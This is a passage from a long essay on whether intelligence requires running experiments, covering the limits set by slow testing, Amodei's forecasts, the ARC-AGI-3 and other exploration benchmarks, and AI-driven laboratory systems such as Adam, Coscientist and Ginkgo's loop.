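| How much faster the travelling gets | Length of the trip | How much faster the whole trip gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 hour 12 minutes | 2.5 times |
| 100 times | 1 hour 1 minute | 2.94 times |
| 1,000 times | 1 hour 7 seconds | 2.99 times |

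If the shopper still spends an hour in the shop, no car can make the trip more than three times faster. But if the shopper drove the first car and used a good list to finish in the shop in half an hour, the whole trip would take 42 minutes, which is 4.3 times faster.

The same arithmetic applies to research. If experiments take a third of a project's time, an infinitely fast thinker that runs the same experiments finishes in a third of the time. To finish in a tenth of the time, it has to cut the experiments to a tenth of the whole project's original length.

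### Six ways to shorten the wait

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways in which thinking could shrink the slow part. Four of them still involve running a test.

Rereading old data is the purest case of thought replacing experiment, and it works if somebody has already recorded the relevant fact. It can also lead to a discovery without explaining it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that about 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database and found a new enzyme system. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the company's experts do not know what the system does.

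A system can also look for a faster test that is as reliable as the slow one. For instance, a blood marker that tracked ageing would spare researchers from waiting decades to see whether a drug lengthens life. But researchers can't rely on the marker until someone has shown, using records that took decades to collect, that people with better readings live longer.

Many quick, unreliable tests can replace one good test if they run in parallel. Suppose a quick test picks the right salt 70 times in 100. The majority result of 15 such tests is right about 95 times in 100, as good as the single careful run in the original example. That holds only if the tests' errors are independent. If all 15 use nickel from the same contaminated jar, they may all be wrong together. Parallel tests also don't help when each one is slow, since a thousand studies of a drug's effects after ten years still take ten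 years.

Combining several tests in one experiment makes the results harder to interpret, but it is worthwhile for a mind that can interpret them easily. In Eberhardt and colleagues' count, ten such experiments replace 999. The researcher still needs equipment that can change many things at once, and has to plan the combinations so that the results will distinguish between the hypotheses.

Better tools may save the most. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering one bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to test, instead of ordering each drug separately. Nobody has such a bacterium, and developing it would presumably take many experiments. Their real example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years using improved methods and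 equipment. This is good evidence that people can reduce a bottleneck by working on it, though doing so may take a decade.

The last suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. The chemists' premixed bottle gives a fast reaction whichever salt drives it, but it doesn't show which salt that is. The method also works only if the builder thought of the true hypothesis. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of navigation satellites that could keep time with or without Einstein's corrections. But the engineers still tested the correction on a trial satellite in 1977, when they left it off for about 20 days, measured how far the clock drifted, and then switched it on.

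Yudkowsky and Soares also compare software with space probes. Programmers try things constantly because a failed attempt wastes little time or money, while the designers of a probe think for years and launch once. The number of experiments people run clearly depends partly on how much time and money each one takes. But even after years of careful thought, engineers still need to test a probe on the ground by shaking, heating and freezing it before they launch it.

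### Einstein and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares offer general relativity as their main historical case. They say the theory was not tested on new data for eight years, until Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington used photographs of a solar eclipse to measure how far the Sun bends starlight. In their view, the delay did not slow any real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was correct.

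Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse of 29 May 1919, so the figure of eight years is wrong for the finished theory. Eight years is the gap between the eclipse and his earlier prediction of the bending of light, published in 1911. That prediction was about half the later value of 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), because it left out the curvature of space.

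Astronomers tried to measure the bending before Einstein corrected his figure. Rain spoiled an attempt in Brazil in 1912, and the outbreak of war stopped a German expedition to Crimea in 1914. Had they succeeded, they would have found about twice the bending Einstein had predicted.

Einstein found the right value without eclipse observations, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but he did have help from old data. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 arcseconds a century. In 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that a draft of the new theory would explain only 18 of them. The finished theory explained all 43, and this was strong evidence for it because it had no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to get that result.

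Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists discounted the Mercury data because they were older than the theory. They call the preference for new observations a crutch for people prone to hindsight and cheating. They have a point, since a fit to old data is suspicious mainly when someone may have adjusted the theory to fit them. A reasoner that kept an honest record of every theory it tried could give old data full weight.

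But the same history shows how far good reasoning can go wrong before anyone checks it. In 1911 Einstein published a prediction of how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. It was half the correct value, and nothing in his calculation showed the error. Le Verrier, who had correctly predicted Neptune, applied the same reasoning to Mercury's orbit in 1859 and predicted another planet close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. Both of Le Verrier's predictions were reasonable when he made them, and astronomers found out which was right by looking through telescopes.

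Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a more capable civilisation that already had spaceflight could have tested relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. The test could be that quick because a clock in a navigation satellite's orbit gains about 38 millionths of a second a day, which atomic clocks can easily detect. But in 1915 nobody had an atomic clock or a rocket that could reach orbit, and building them took decades of experiments.

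### When a simulation is good enough

Simulation could reduce the wait for results, because a computer can run through a year of events in minutes. But Kelly argued that researchers still have to check a simulation against the thing it represents, which moves at its own speed. That check may be a small part of the work or most of it, depending on the subject.

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to control a robot hand. The program practised only in simulation, where it could drop a block any number of times without breaking anything. The simulation was not accurate, so the researchers kept changing the friction, the weights and the sizes of the parts. A program that worked across all these variations could also work on the real hand, where it turned a real block to the face they asked for. In effect, the program worked whichever hypothesis about friction was true. The researchers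 still needed the real hand to find out that they had succeeded, but each attempt took only seconds or minutes.

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which has spared biologists many laboratory measurements. It could do this because it had learned from shapes that biologists had measured over decades. *Contra EY*, an online reply to Yudkowsky, objects that AlphaFold 2 gave a single stable shape for each protein, although real proteins change shape. It also objects that AlphaFold 2 did not cover groups of proteins or the small molecules that attach to them. Later versions predict many of these groups and attachments, so part of the objection is out of date.

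However, a protein's shape only partly determines whether a drug works. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Google's parent Alphabet built on this research, has worked for years to get a drug into human trials. It postponed its target to the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. The robotics researchers could rely on well-understood mechanics and see a failure at once. Nobody has an equally good model of the human body, and a harmful side effect may take years to appear.

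MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up research unevenly for this reason. They predict the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where much of the research can proceed through reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains in particle physics and drug development.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

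In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a research project may gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else, such as data or time for cells to grow. His example of missing data, like Kelly's, is particle physics, where physicists already have plenty of theories and superintelligent physicists might not do much better until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

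Amodei nevertheless expects greater intelligence to speed up biology considerably. Major discoveries often come from the same few researchers, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He doubts it could fit a century into one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

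As with the shopping trip, a project can go ten times faster only if less than a tenth of it is unavoidable waiting, and many drug trials don't meet that condition. But Amodei's estimate is about the number of discoveries per year, which can also rise if more projects run at once. If every drug needs at least a year of testing, a hundred projects run side by side can deliver a hundred drugs, but only at the end of that year. Amodei thinks a year might be enough for drugs with large effects, because trials are slow partly to measure small benefits. He points to the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

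*Contra EY* is more pessimistic, concluding from the history of technology that even a superintelligence would need about 30 years to produce something truly new. Its examples include the 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass-produced aircraft and the 40 years from relativity to the atomic bomb. But these figures cover years when nobody had the right idea or the money, as well as time spent on experiments. Most of the 40 years passed before anyone discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the bomb followed within seven years. CRISPR's history is similar, since better thinking could have shortened the 25 years of neglect but not the time the cells took to grow.

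Amodei concludes that an AI which only analysed data would miss most of the opportunity. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that would design and run experiments, by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. This is a strong argument that an AI useful to biology would be involved in experiments, but it doesn't show that intelligence consists in running them, and Amodei doesn't claim it does. He defines intelligence as general problem-solving ability and lists the power to direct experiments separately, among the "interfaces" a powerful AI would have. The AI wouldn't have to be an agent either, since people could run the tests it ranked highest.

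Amodei's later statements keep the same limit but differ in emphasis. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats that a powerful AI would direct experiments and might have to wait for results from the physical world. In November 2026, in a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade". Drug executives disagreed, according to Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly thought the prediction unlikely, and said that most of biology remains unmapped and that randomised trials in people are the slowest step. Amodei was more cautious when the shares began trading nine days after the video came out, saying, "Experiments and clinical trials will still take time" (Open Magazine, *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical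 Progress in 10?*).

According to a commenter whom Kalinic cites, the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years to get from first human test to American approval. If that figure is right and trials do not get faster, even a perfect drug first tested in humans in November 2026 would reach patients in about 2040. The prediction for investors therefore depends much more on shortening trials than on thinking of better drugs.

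## Do tests that require exploration measure something that question-and-answer tests miss?

Applying a definition of intelligence to a machine requires turning the definition into a test. If intelligence is defined as prediction, an examiner can give the machine some data and ask what comes next, but if it is defined as getting results, the examiner has to let the machine act. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has designed tests of both kinds.

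Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the late 1990s, asks for the next letter in a series. An easy item is "a, d, g, j", and the answer is m. A harder one is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which alternates between a series that runs backwards from a and one that moves forward two letters at a time. The answer is g. An item's difficulty is the length of the shortest program that prints the series plus the logarithm of the program's running time, so it doesn't depend on who takes the test. The first item has a difficulty of 9 and the second 12.

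In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that did about as well as an average person on several IQ tests, which contain many questions like these. The program could do nothing else, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence of general intelligence in a machine, even if it is good evidence in a person.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an interactive test in 2010. The system moves between linked cells where two objects, called Good and Evil, leave rewards and penalties, and it has to learn where to go. A system that moves at random should average zero. The test leaves out worlds where one wrong move ends any chance of reward. Legg and Hutter's measure includes such worlds, which can make exploring look unwise. The worlds also get harder as the system does better, so the examiner can stop at any point and still have a score.

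A year later, they and several colleagues gave a version of the test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. The people and the algorithm scored about the same. Nobody thinks Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, so letting the system act had not fixed the problem. The worlds were too simple to require any ability that people have and Q-learning lacks.

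### Learning from little

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in a 2019 paper that measuring skill is a mistake, because a designer can buy any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the *efficiency* with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, the score for a task is

difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience).

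Suppose two systems attempt a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with 0.2 of the relevant knowledge. If one masters the task after 0.1 units of experience and the other after 1.0, they score 2 and 0.5, although they end up equally skilled.

In this definition, experience can mean either examples that a teacher provides or the results of one's own actions, so the definition belongs to neither family. Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, used examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the format but needs longer chains of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

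The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that AI companies' models have been trained on many such puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering for the colours, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. A model trained on millions of similar puzzles may score well without learning efficiently.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

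The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules the player has already met. Random play should almost never succeed beyond the opening levels. Only 25 of the games are public, and the foundation scores commercial models on 55 others, called the semi-private set. Using separate games matters because the foundation has released a program that gets 100 per cent on the public ones by replaying human moves, much as Block's imaginary machine looks up its replies.

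The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes, *a*, compared with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (*h*/*a*)², with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15.

Every action counts, whether the player is trying things out or carrying out a solution, but thinking does not. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that even restarting a level counts. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions.

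| Player | Actions spent finding the rules | Actions spent winning | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 8 | 12 | 100% |
| Thorough explorer | 28 | 12 | 25% |
| Player who guesses the rules correctly | 0 | 12 | Above 100%, at the cap |
| Player who guesses wrongly and persists | – | Never wins | 0% |

The thorough explorer loses so much because of the squaring, which *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls a "quadratic exploration penalty". Like a reward seeker, a player of these games should explore only when it expects the information to save more actions than exploring uses. The best score goes to a player that doesn't need to explore.

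Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so someone who plays the first three perfectly and then gets stuck receives 6/15, or 40 per cent.

### What the human baseline means

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it went into the set if at least two of them finished every level, so an individual player may score far below 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average person at 48 per cent, while Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says people reliably score above 90. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, but its figure fits the scoring rules better, since anyone who gives up halfway loses the levels that count most.

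The baseline has also become easier to match. At launch, it was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, the foundation replaced it with roughly the middle player among those who completed the level. The change did not affect the early verdict, because every leading model scored below 1 per cent under both rules.

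### From under 1 per cent to 100

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score under the April rules, at 0.5 per cent. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with figures for the two harnesses, the software through which a model sees the game and makes its moves. Some of the harness figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

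| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
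| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are 2.5 points apart on the fixed puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 55 points apart on the games, under the same harness. Opus 5 scores slightly lower than Sol on the puzzles but almost four times as high on the games. So the games evidently measure something that the puzzles miss, at least among models that can solve nearly all the puzzles.

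The gap could partly reflect how long companies had had to practise, rather than exploration, because the puzzles had been public in some form for seven years by then and the games for a few months. Opus 5 was the first model in the table to do really well, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the format became public. That doesn't show Anthropic trained it for the test, but results on another benchmark give some reason to suspect it. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

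A player who knows the rules before the first move has not explored anything. Knowing them may still be a sign of intelligence, since a chemist who has seen a hundred similar reactions also needs fewer tests. But a high score on ARC-AGI-3 could come from good experiments or from good guesses, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it learned to win. Instead, leading models seem either to understand a game and play it about as efficiently as people do, or not to understand it at all.

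### One model, two scores

A person playing one of these games remembers the previous move. A model has only what the harness passes back to it. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which to keep, and the rest of its reasoning is gone by the next turn. The provider adapter keeps the hidden reasoning from turn to turn, and when the history gets too long it uses the company's own method of condensing it. Here is how Astra did at several settings for the amount of reasoning:

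| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no extra reasoning and a good memory beat Astra with maximum reasoning and a poor memory by 34 points. The adapter runs also cost less. Under the standard harness, a little reasoning was worse than none. This may be because a model told not to reason in private works things out in its visible reply, where it can keep them, but this is a guess.

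Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is arguably a better measure of its ability than its score on the standard harness, where it has to rely on notes, a handicap that no human player had. Someone with severe amnesia who had to play from a notebook would probably do badly, and few people would blame their ability to explore. But deciding what to write down is a skill, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which the organisers wrote before the launch, listed memory among the capabilities that the games would test. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to win using only its notes.

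Notebooks and calculators raised the same question of where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. Chollet's practical answer, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is to ban any harness that was made for the test or contains knowledge of it, and to allow general settings open to every customer. This is a sensible rule. In early trials, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. Much of the intelligence behind the first result evidently came from the people who built the harness. The adapter contains nothing about the games, so Astra must have worked out the rules itself.

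Memory accounts for only part of the difference between models. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning retained and its history condensed, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Astra, with similar settings, got at least 96.7 per cent on the semi-private games, which are harder, so something other than memory improved between July and September.

Tests that require exploration might also be measuring perception. Models can receive the screen as a grid of numbers, while people see coloured shapes, and the full title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* includes the claim that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3. The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 disagrees because a model with the right handcrafted strategy can win through the same interface. But a handcrafted strategy can include instructions on what to look for, which would leave less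 for the model to perceive on its own.

### Testing the experimenter

ARC-AGI-3 leaves much of experimental science untested. ARC Prize says the games are deterministic and closed-ended. If pressing a key moves a block once, it will do so again in the same situation, so a player doesn't need repeated trials to confirm an effect or to rule out random noise.

Other tests score how well a system experiments, as the two switches illustrate. Suppose a system has to find out whether X drives Y or a timer drives both. Holding X on has an expected gain of 0.073 bits. Holding Y on can't tell the two explanations apart, so an examiner can record a loss of 0.073 bits for a system that chooses it, before anyone sees the result. If the system holds X on instead and Y comes on, the correct probability for "X drives Y" is 61.5 per cent. A system that answers 95 per cent chose the right experiment but overestimated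 how strongly the result supports that explanation.

BoxingGym, which Kanishk Gandhi, Michael Li and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025, tests these two abilities separately in roughly this way. It has ten simulated settings from fields such as ecology and psychology, and the results in each depend partly on chance. In one, the system picks a time and learns how many members of a population have caught a disease by then. In another, it offers people different sums of money now or later to find out how they value waiting. BoxingGym compares the information each experiment should yield with what other experiments would have yielded. To test what the system concluded, it has the system explain its findings in words to a second model that has seen no data, then measures how well the second model predicts.

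GPT-4o did poorly at both parts, and letting it build explicit statistical models of its data did not reliably help. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so we can't use this result to predict what Astra would do. The result does show that a system can fail in both ways at once, which we couldn't see from a single score for winning.

AutumnBench, also from 2025, by Archana Warrier and colleagues, separates exploration from testing. The player first explores one of 43 small grid worlds, with no goal or score and unlimited restarts. The player then faces a challenge, which may be to fill in a hidden part of a scene, reach a given state, or notice when a rule has changed. Exploration carries no penalty, so the player has no reason to limit it, and because the challenge comes later, the player can't win by reaching the goal by chance while exploring.

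The researchers compared 517 people with three leading models of the time, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and people did clearly better. Giving the models more computing power helped in only some worlds. The models did worse partly because of how they chose experiments. People often restarted a world, or did nothing for a turn to see what would happen anyway, which both help isolate the effect of an action, but the models rarely did either. Another reason was that the models tended to keep a rule they had formed early, even when later evidence contradicted it.

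A third 2025 test, NewtonBench, measures whether models can discover physical laws. It alters familiar laws, for example by changing an exponent in the law of gravity, so that remembering the textbook doesn't help. The model sets the inputs, such as masses and distances, receives the measurements, and has to state the formula. Models often succeeded when the physical system was simple, but they did much worse when the measurements contained even a little noise. Some of the stronger models also did worse when they could run code, because they stopped experimenting early and tried to fit a formula to the data they already had. Anyone who saw only the wrong formula would have thought these models had failed at analysis, when they had failed to choose further experiments.

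In the evidence so far, models failed in both ways, and the mix varied with the task. A cleaner test would borrow the design of Held and Hein's kitten carousel. One model explores a world, and a second receives the complete record of what the first did and saw. If the second does as well as the first on the questions that follow, choosing the actions gave no advantage beyond the data. If a model does much better with a skilled explorer's record than with its own, its weakness is in choosing actions. ARC-AGI-3 can't easily provide this comparison because its score combines how well a model finds the rules with how well it uses them.

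### How much of this does general intelligence require?

People often discuss such results as evidence for or against artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the main definitions of AGI differ. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games are much simpler than the real world.

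OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is based on action, but only toward goals that people pay for. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that a game score is only indirect evidence of meeting it, and that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of tasks from real occupations. The definition also depends on the economy. If employers stopped paying for a kind of work because machines did it cheaply, a system could move closer to AGI or further from it without changing.

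Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks, and higher levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles. The tasks are cognitive rather than physical, and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The scale measures what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, and a separate scale describes how much autonomy people give it. By this definition, Compass, which chooses the best test but leaves the chemists to run it, could qualify as AGI as easily as Bench, which has a robot.

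*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, stays closest to psychology. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities drawn from research on human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems and storing long-term memories. Each ability is worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

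Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength in one ability to make up for the lack of another, such as rereading a huge amount of text because it has no long-term memory. Condensing the history of a game looks like an example. By their standard, Astra's near-perfect score with the adapter would show that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but not whether it could remember them a week later.

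None of the four definitions requires a system to run a physical experiment. The charter comes nearest, since some valuable work happens in laboratories, but a system could do "most" valuable work without doing that part. Ledger would have trouble with all four definitions. It lacks the autonomy the charter requires, and it can't ask for help or learn a game by playing it. It could still earn a good deal of credit on the list of ten abilities, because an examiner can test knowledge, mathematics and much of reasoning by asking how probable various answers are.

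## What experiments do AI systems now design and run?

Real labs rarely divide the work as neatly as the imaginary lab with Ledger, Compass and Bench. When a company announces that its AI ran an experiment, the AI may have chosen a temperature, written instructions for a robot, or suggested a test that a technician carried out by hand. To judge such a claim, we need to know who designed the experiment, who approved it and who performed it.

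King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, rates AI systems from 0 to 5 by how much of the scientific work they do without people. A level 1 system does one task that people define, such as analysing a dataset. A level 3 system chooses experiments, runs them and learns from the results, but people set the question and the actions it can choose from. A level 5 system would find its own problems and invent its own methods. The scale measures only independence, so a level 5 system could produce less valuable results than a level 3 system. King, who led the team that built some of the first AI scientists, thinks that no system yet matches a first-rate human scientist in breadth or independence. Tie, Zhou and Sun (2025), in *A Survey of AI Scientists*, reviewed more than 50 systems and found that most did well at only two or three of six stages of research, from reading the literature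 to producing a finished paper.

### What Adam and Coscientist could vary

In 2009, King's team published its main results from Adam, a robot that studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast makes certain enzymes but not which genes code for them. Adam used a logical model of yeast's chemistry to guess the genes. To test a guess, it took yeast that lacked the gene, added a nutrient connected with the missing enzyme, and compared the yeast's growth with that of ordinary yeast. It then updated the probabilities of its guesses and chose the next test. Technicians only refilled supplies and removed waste. Adam tested 20 guesses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 guesses that had no earlier evidence.

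Adam could vary only which gene was missing and what went into the broth, and it measured only growth. In 2004, the team had shown that its method of choosing tests cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest test, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

A small example shows why the cheapest test can be a bad buy. Suppose one of eight genes, all equally likely, codes for an enzyme. A $10 test checks a single gene, and a $15 test shows which half of the remaining genes contains the right one. Checking the genes one at a time costs $43.75 on average. Running the $15 test once and then checking the remaining four genes one at a time costs 15 + 22.50 = $37.50, and no other plan is cheaper. King gives the general rule as

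V(H) = min over e of [c(e) + Σ P(o | e, H) V(H after o)], summed over the outcomes o.

Here V(H) is the expected cost of finding out which hypothesis in H is true, and c(e) is the cost of experiment e. Finding the plan with the lowest expected cost quickly becomes impractical as the number of hypotheses grows, so real systems use shortcuts such as looking only a step or two ahead.

Coscientist, which chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described in 2023, connected the language model GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and a robot that dispenses liquids. The chemists asked it to carry out two well-known reactions that use palladium to join molecules. It looked up suitable conditions, calculated the quantities and wrote the robot's code. When it got the name of a command wrong, it consulted the manual and corrected the code. The chemists moved the plates between instruments by hand but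 made none of the decisions. Both reactions gave the expected product.

Coscientist could vary its experiments far more than Adam could, since it could attempt any procedure it could find and turn into code for its equipment. But chemists had used both of these reactions for decades, so there was nothing for it to discover by running them. In another task it looked for better reaction conditions, but it got its results from a table of reactions that other people had already run.

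### Laboratories on a loop

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed experiments to make a standard test protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell machinery instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, software checked that the robots could make them, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory mixed and measured them and sent the results back to GPT-5. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the cost of the protein was about 40 per cent below the previous best. People chose the protein and the goal and kept the robots supplied.

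This is a closed loop, since each round's results influenced the next round's recipes. But GPT-5 was looking for a cheap recipe, not trying to find out how the mixture works. King makes the same distinction between optimising and learning. If the only goal were a fast reaction, the chemists' premixed bottle would be enough.

Other systems do choose experiments to learn from. King describes BATCHIE, a statistical method that picks combinations of cancer drugs to test so that it can predict how untested combinations will perform. In a screen of 206 drugs on 16 cell lines, it made useful predictions after about 4 per cent of the possible experiments. BATCHIE is not a language model and has no general knowledge of chemistry, so choosing an informative test can evidently be a fairly narrow skill.

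Some laboratories use language models to carry out experiments that other people designed. King gives the example of the Autonomous Chemputer Reaction Agents (2026), which take a procedure from a published paper, translate it into a programming language for chemistry, and identify and revise any steps that the equipment can't perform. The laboratory then runs the procedure and checks the product.

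Even this takes some judgement. King quotes a yeast protocol with the instruction to incubate a culture "with shaking overnight". That could mean 12 hours or 24, at 20 revolutions per minute or 400, and the cells may end up in different states as a result. A robot needs an exact time and speed, so a person or a machine has to decide what the original scientists meant.

An AI system can also run a test correctly but misread the result. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days with robots that planned and revised their own recipes. Chemists who re-examined its X-ray data concluded that the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products and that the lab had found no new materials. Human chemists can make the same mistake, but automated analysis can repeat it in every sample before anyone checks.

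### Experiments on people

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents from the Australian company Explore Science that proposed hypotheses, designed a study, recruited and tested 288 people online, analysed the data and wrote the papers. Humans gave the system three established psychological measures, which tested short-term visual memory, the ability to rotate shapes in the mind, and the vividness of mental images. In its autonomous mode, the system went from hypothesis to manuscript without waiting for human decisions, although researchers could step in at any stage.

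The system completed three studies, but only the first collected data. The other two used that data, from 288 people, to test different hypotheses. All three reported that an expected relationship was absent or negligible. For example, people with precise visual memories were not noticeably better at rotating shapes, and people with vivid imagery were no more influenced by what they had seen on the previous trial.

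These null results are hard to interpret. In the first study, the system attributed them to the "reliability paradox", in which a task that affects everyone in much the same way leaves few stable differences between people to measure. Suppose two abilities have a true correlation of 0.2, but only half the variation in each test's scores reflects real differences. The expected correlation between the scores falls to 0.2 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.1. With 288 people and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a study would detect a correlation of 0.1 only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 93 per cent for a correlation of 0.2. A good designer would consider this problem before recruiting participants. The system's explanation may be correct, but it also gives reason to doubt that the tasks suited the question.

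Wehr and colleagues judge the system to be comparable in rigour to experienced researchers, but they find weaknesses in its conceptual nuance and theoretical interpretation. Several of the team work for the company that owns the system, so an independent assessment would be more convincing.

The expense of paying participants would limit such research. Each project took about 17 hours of computing and cost about $114, excluding payments to participants, which came to about $4,500 for all three projects, or about 93 per cent of the total. Even if the AI's work became free, a new study of the same size would cost nearly as much as before. Reusing the data was much cheaper, but it limited the system to questions that the original tasks covered.

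### Designs that other people test

Claude has designed proteins for other laboratories to make. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign to produce minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many medicines work similarly, by attaching to a protein and blocking it.

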